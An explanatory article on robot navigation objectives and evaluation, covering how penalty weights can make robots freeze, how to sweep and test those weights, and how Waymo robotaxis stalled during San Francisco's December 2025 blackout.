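A team can measure the delay a robot causes other people by running the same scene with and without the robot. If a robot stops in a doorway for 30 seconds and holds up four people for that time, it delays its own trip by 30 seconds and theirs by two minutes in total.

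Stationary time doesn't catch a robot that drives in circles, so the guidelines also count a failure to progress whenever the robot gets no closer to its goal for a set period. This measure can wrongly flag a robot that has to drive away from its goal to get around a long wall. The result depends on the chosen period and distance, so the guidelines call for researchers to publish both.

### Which evaluations count stopping as a failure?

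*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* treats time-outs and lack of progress as failures, but not stationary time, which it only measures. This is reasonable, since a robot that waits for someone to cross is behaving correctly. In its standard test of a robot and a person meeting head-on, the robot fails if it hits the person or does not leave the area in time.

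Driving research often uses less detailed measures. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common measures. A car that stops permanently and a car that crashes both lower the success rate. Readers can tell the two apart only if a paper reports both the success and collision rates, and every trip that neither succeeded nor crashed ended in a time-out.

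*OASIS* reports all three outcomes for a simulated robot. Its learned policy picks nearby subgoals, and a controller drives the robot to them. The table compares the full system with two simpler versions over 500 trips each.

| Version | Success | Collision | Time-out | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.4% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 10.0 s |
| Without barrier-function constraints | 68.8% | 30.8% | 0.4% | 9.2 s |
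| Straight to the goal, without those constraints | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0% | 6.3 s |

The last version has the fewest time-outs and the shortest trips, but it crashes on two trips in five. Its average time looks good partly because the average excludes failed trips.

*OASIS* also penalizes emergency stops during training. After each interval of up to four control steps, the policy loses 1 point multiplied by the share of steps with an emergency stop, plus 0.5 points multiplied by the share in which the controller's main calculation failed. The robot makes an emergency stop only when both the main calculation and a backup fail, so one emergency stop in four steps incurs both penalties and loses 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 points.

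This discourages the policy from choosing subgoals that the controller can't handle. It has no effect on a robot whose controller works normally and picks a speed close to zero. The published results also leave out how often the robot made emergency stops. The simulated obstacles ignore the robot, so the tests can't measure how much the robot delays others.

### Scoring simple behaviours first

A team can check for freezing before training by calculating the scores of a few simple behaviours. The parked-car comparison by Knox and colleagues used two such behaviours. The test is more useful if it also includes heading straight for the goal and following the route the designers want.

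Suppose a robot earns 20 points for arriving, loses 20 for a collision, and loses 0.1 for every second, with a limit of 60 seconds. The direct route through a narrow gap takes 10 seconds, and a route through a wider door takes 20. Before weighting, the barrier term totals 10 for the gap route, 4 for the door route, 3 for a deliberate crash two seconds away, and 0 for staying at the starting point. The table gives the total scores at three barrier weights, assuming that neither the gap route nor the door route ends in a collision.

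| Behaviour | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Crash at once | −20.5 | −23.2 | −50.2 |
| Straight through the gap | 18 | 9 | −81 |
| Around by the door | 17.6 | 14 | −22 |

As the penalty weight rises, the best behaviour changes from taking the gap to taking the door at about 0.17, and from taking the door to staying parked at 6. The designers may want the first change but not the second.

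The team should score each behaviour again with the discount factor planned for training. At a weight of 1, the gap scores 0.64 and the door 0.35, assuming ten steps per second, a discount factor of 0.99, and a barrier penalty applied halfway along each route. Discounting shrinks the reward for arriving later, so the robot now chooses the narrow gap.

### Sweeping the weights

The next step is to vary one weight at a time and watch what the robot does, since it may find a behaviour that isn't among the simple ones. The values to try should be multiples of the first guess, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times, because a useful weight can be many times larger or smaller. The team only has to rerun a planner at each value, but it has to retrain a learned policy, preferably with several random seeds to avoid mistaking one bad run for the effect of the weight.

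At each weight, the team records arrivals, collisions, time-outs and stationary time. A sudden jump in any of them suggests the robot has switched behaviour. In the example, a weight of 5 looks safe in an empty building, but it is close to the jump at 6. If a crowd makes the barrier totals five times as large, the robot switches to parking at a weight of 1.2. A weight of 1 would still work, but with little margin.

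Because the weights interact, the team should also vary pairs of them near each jump.

It also helps to record every term separately. On the route through the door at a weight of 1, arrival adds 20 points, time subtracts 2 and the barrier term subtracts 4. Arrival makes up 77% of the points added or subtracted, but it doesn't affect the choice between the door and the gap, since both routes reach the goal. The route through the gap loses 1 point less for time but 6 more for the barrier term.

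Another warning sign is a large reward that a robot would also collect by standing still, as with the small humanoid that stopped in front of stepping stones.

### Testing outside the training conditions

A policy can pass all these checks and still depend on details of its training scenes. For example, without a barrier term, Hao's robot arm usually failed when the pillars were much larger than those in training. Tests should therefore include larger obstacles, faster hazards and denser crowds than the policy saw in training.

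Testing in denser crowds can reveal differences between policies that perform similarly in sparse ones. With three moving obstacles, *OASIS* succeeded on 96% of trips, and a version without feedback or penalties for failed calculations succeeded on 94%. With seven moving obstacles and one more static one, the success rates were 56% and 37%. The overall average of 77.4% is far from the results in either setting. Robots in crowds can slow down badly before they freeze, so tests should increase density in small steps and record stationary time at each.

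A hazard's speed matters because it determines how much warning the robot gets. If the robot detects vehicles 6 metres away, it has 3 seconds to react to one approaching at 2 m/s, but only 1.5 seconds at 4 m/s. Because a late dodge takes much more effort, a robot that moves out of the way of the slower vehicle may stay put for the faster one.

Test results also depend on who takes part. Participants in the symposium behind *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* described robots that avoided collisions with their developers but ran into visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. Tests with newcomers and people who don't cooperate would give a fairer result.

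Rare freezing also takes many trips to find, for the same reason that recordings of ordinary driving can miss rare hazards.

### What stopped robotaxis cost San Francisco

A stationary robotaxi can do a lot of harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

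SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes in Waymo's data, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Even at two minutes each, those stops add up to more than 50 hours.

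*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes company data in which Waymo's cars cause far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency responses. Both findings can be true, because a crash rate does not measure such disruptions.

A success rate could also look reassuring. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 63 retrievals happened at dark signals, that is fewer than one per 100 crossings, and nobody could tell from that rate that an ambulance was waiting.

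Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) relays Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that so many requests came in at once that the responses were delayed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars also lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, and that about 70 dispatchers serve the global fleet at any time.

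A rough calculation shows why tests with one car would miss this. Suppose each request takes a dispatcher one minute. If 800 cars each ask for help every five minutes, 160 requests arrive per minute, and with 70 dispatchers the backlog grows by 90 requests a minute. If only one car in 20 is asking, eight requests arrive per minute and nobody waits. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving them in a particular order. To reveal either problem, a test has to include many cars that need help at the same time.

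Waymo cars have also obstructed traffic outside the blackout. In March 2026, a stationary Waymo car forced an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo paused service in the city after several cars held up traffic on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

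Public records rarely include a vehicle's objective, and none of these accounts includes Waymo's. The accounts show that stopping can cause harm, but not that a badly chosen penalty caused it. Waymo's own explanation of the blackout incident points to its confirmation procedure.

Basic facts about the stops were hard to get. In January, a Waymo lawyer called the number of stalled cars a "trade secret", according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

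### Finding out why a robot stopped

A city can use complaints to count stops without the operator's help. Futurism's *Beta Tested* describes how San Francisco's traffic centre first flagged complaints about "unplanned stops" and later gained a separate category for driverless cars. Complaints miss unreported stops, however, and can't show why a vehicle stopped.

The operator can learn more about each stop if the software records how long it lasted, where it happened, who had to wait and how it ended. The record should also include the options the software considered and the score of each term. Engineers can then replay the stop, add any reasonable route the software missed, and compare that route's score with the score for waiting.

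| What the replay shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable route scored lower than waiting | the weights, or an exaggerated risk estimate | the objective or the forecast |
| A reasonable route scored higher, but the robot didn't take it | incomplete learning or too short a search | the training or the planner |
| Every way forward broke a constraint | conflicting or overly strict limits | the constraints or the fallback |
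| The robot was waiting for a person to answer | the operating procedure | staffing, or when the robot asks |

Learned policies don't usually compare routes as they drive, so engineers would have to simulate the alternatives afterwards. The simulation has to use only the information the robot had at the time, because a route that looks clear in hindsight may have been hidden from its sensors.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* recommends turning problems that recur in deployment, such as the freezing robot, into repeatable test scenes. By rerunning these scenes after every change to the weights, a team can catch the return of a freezing problem before redeployment.
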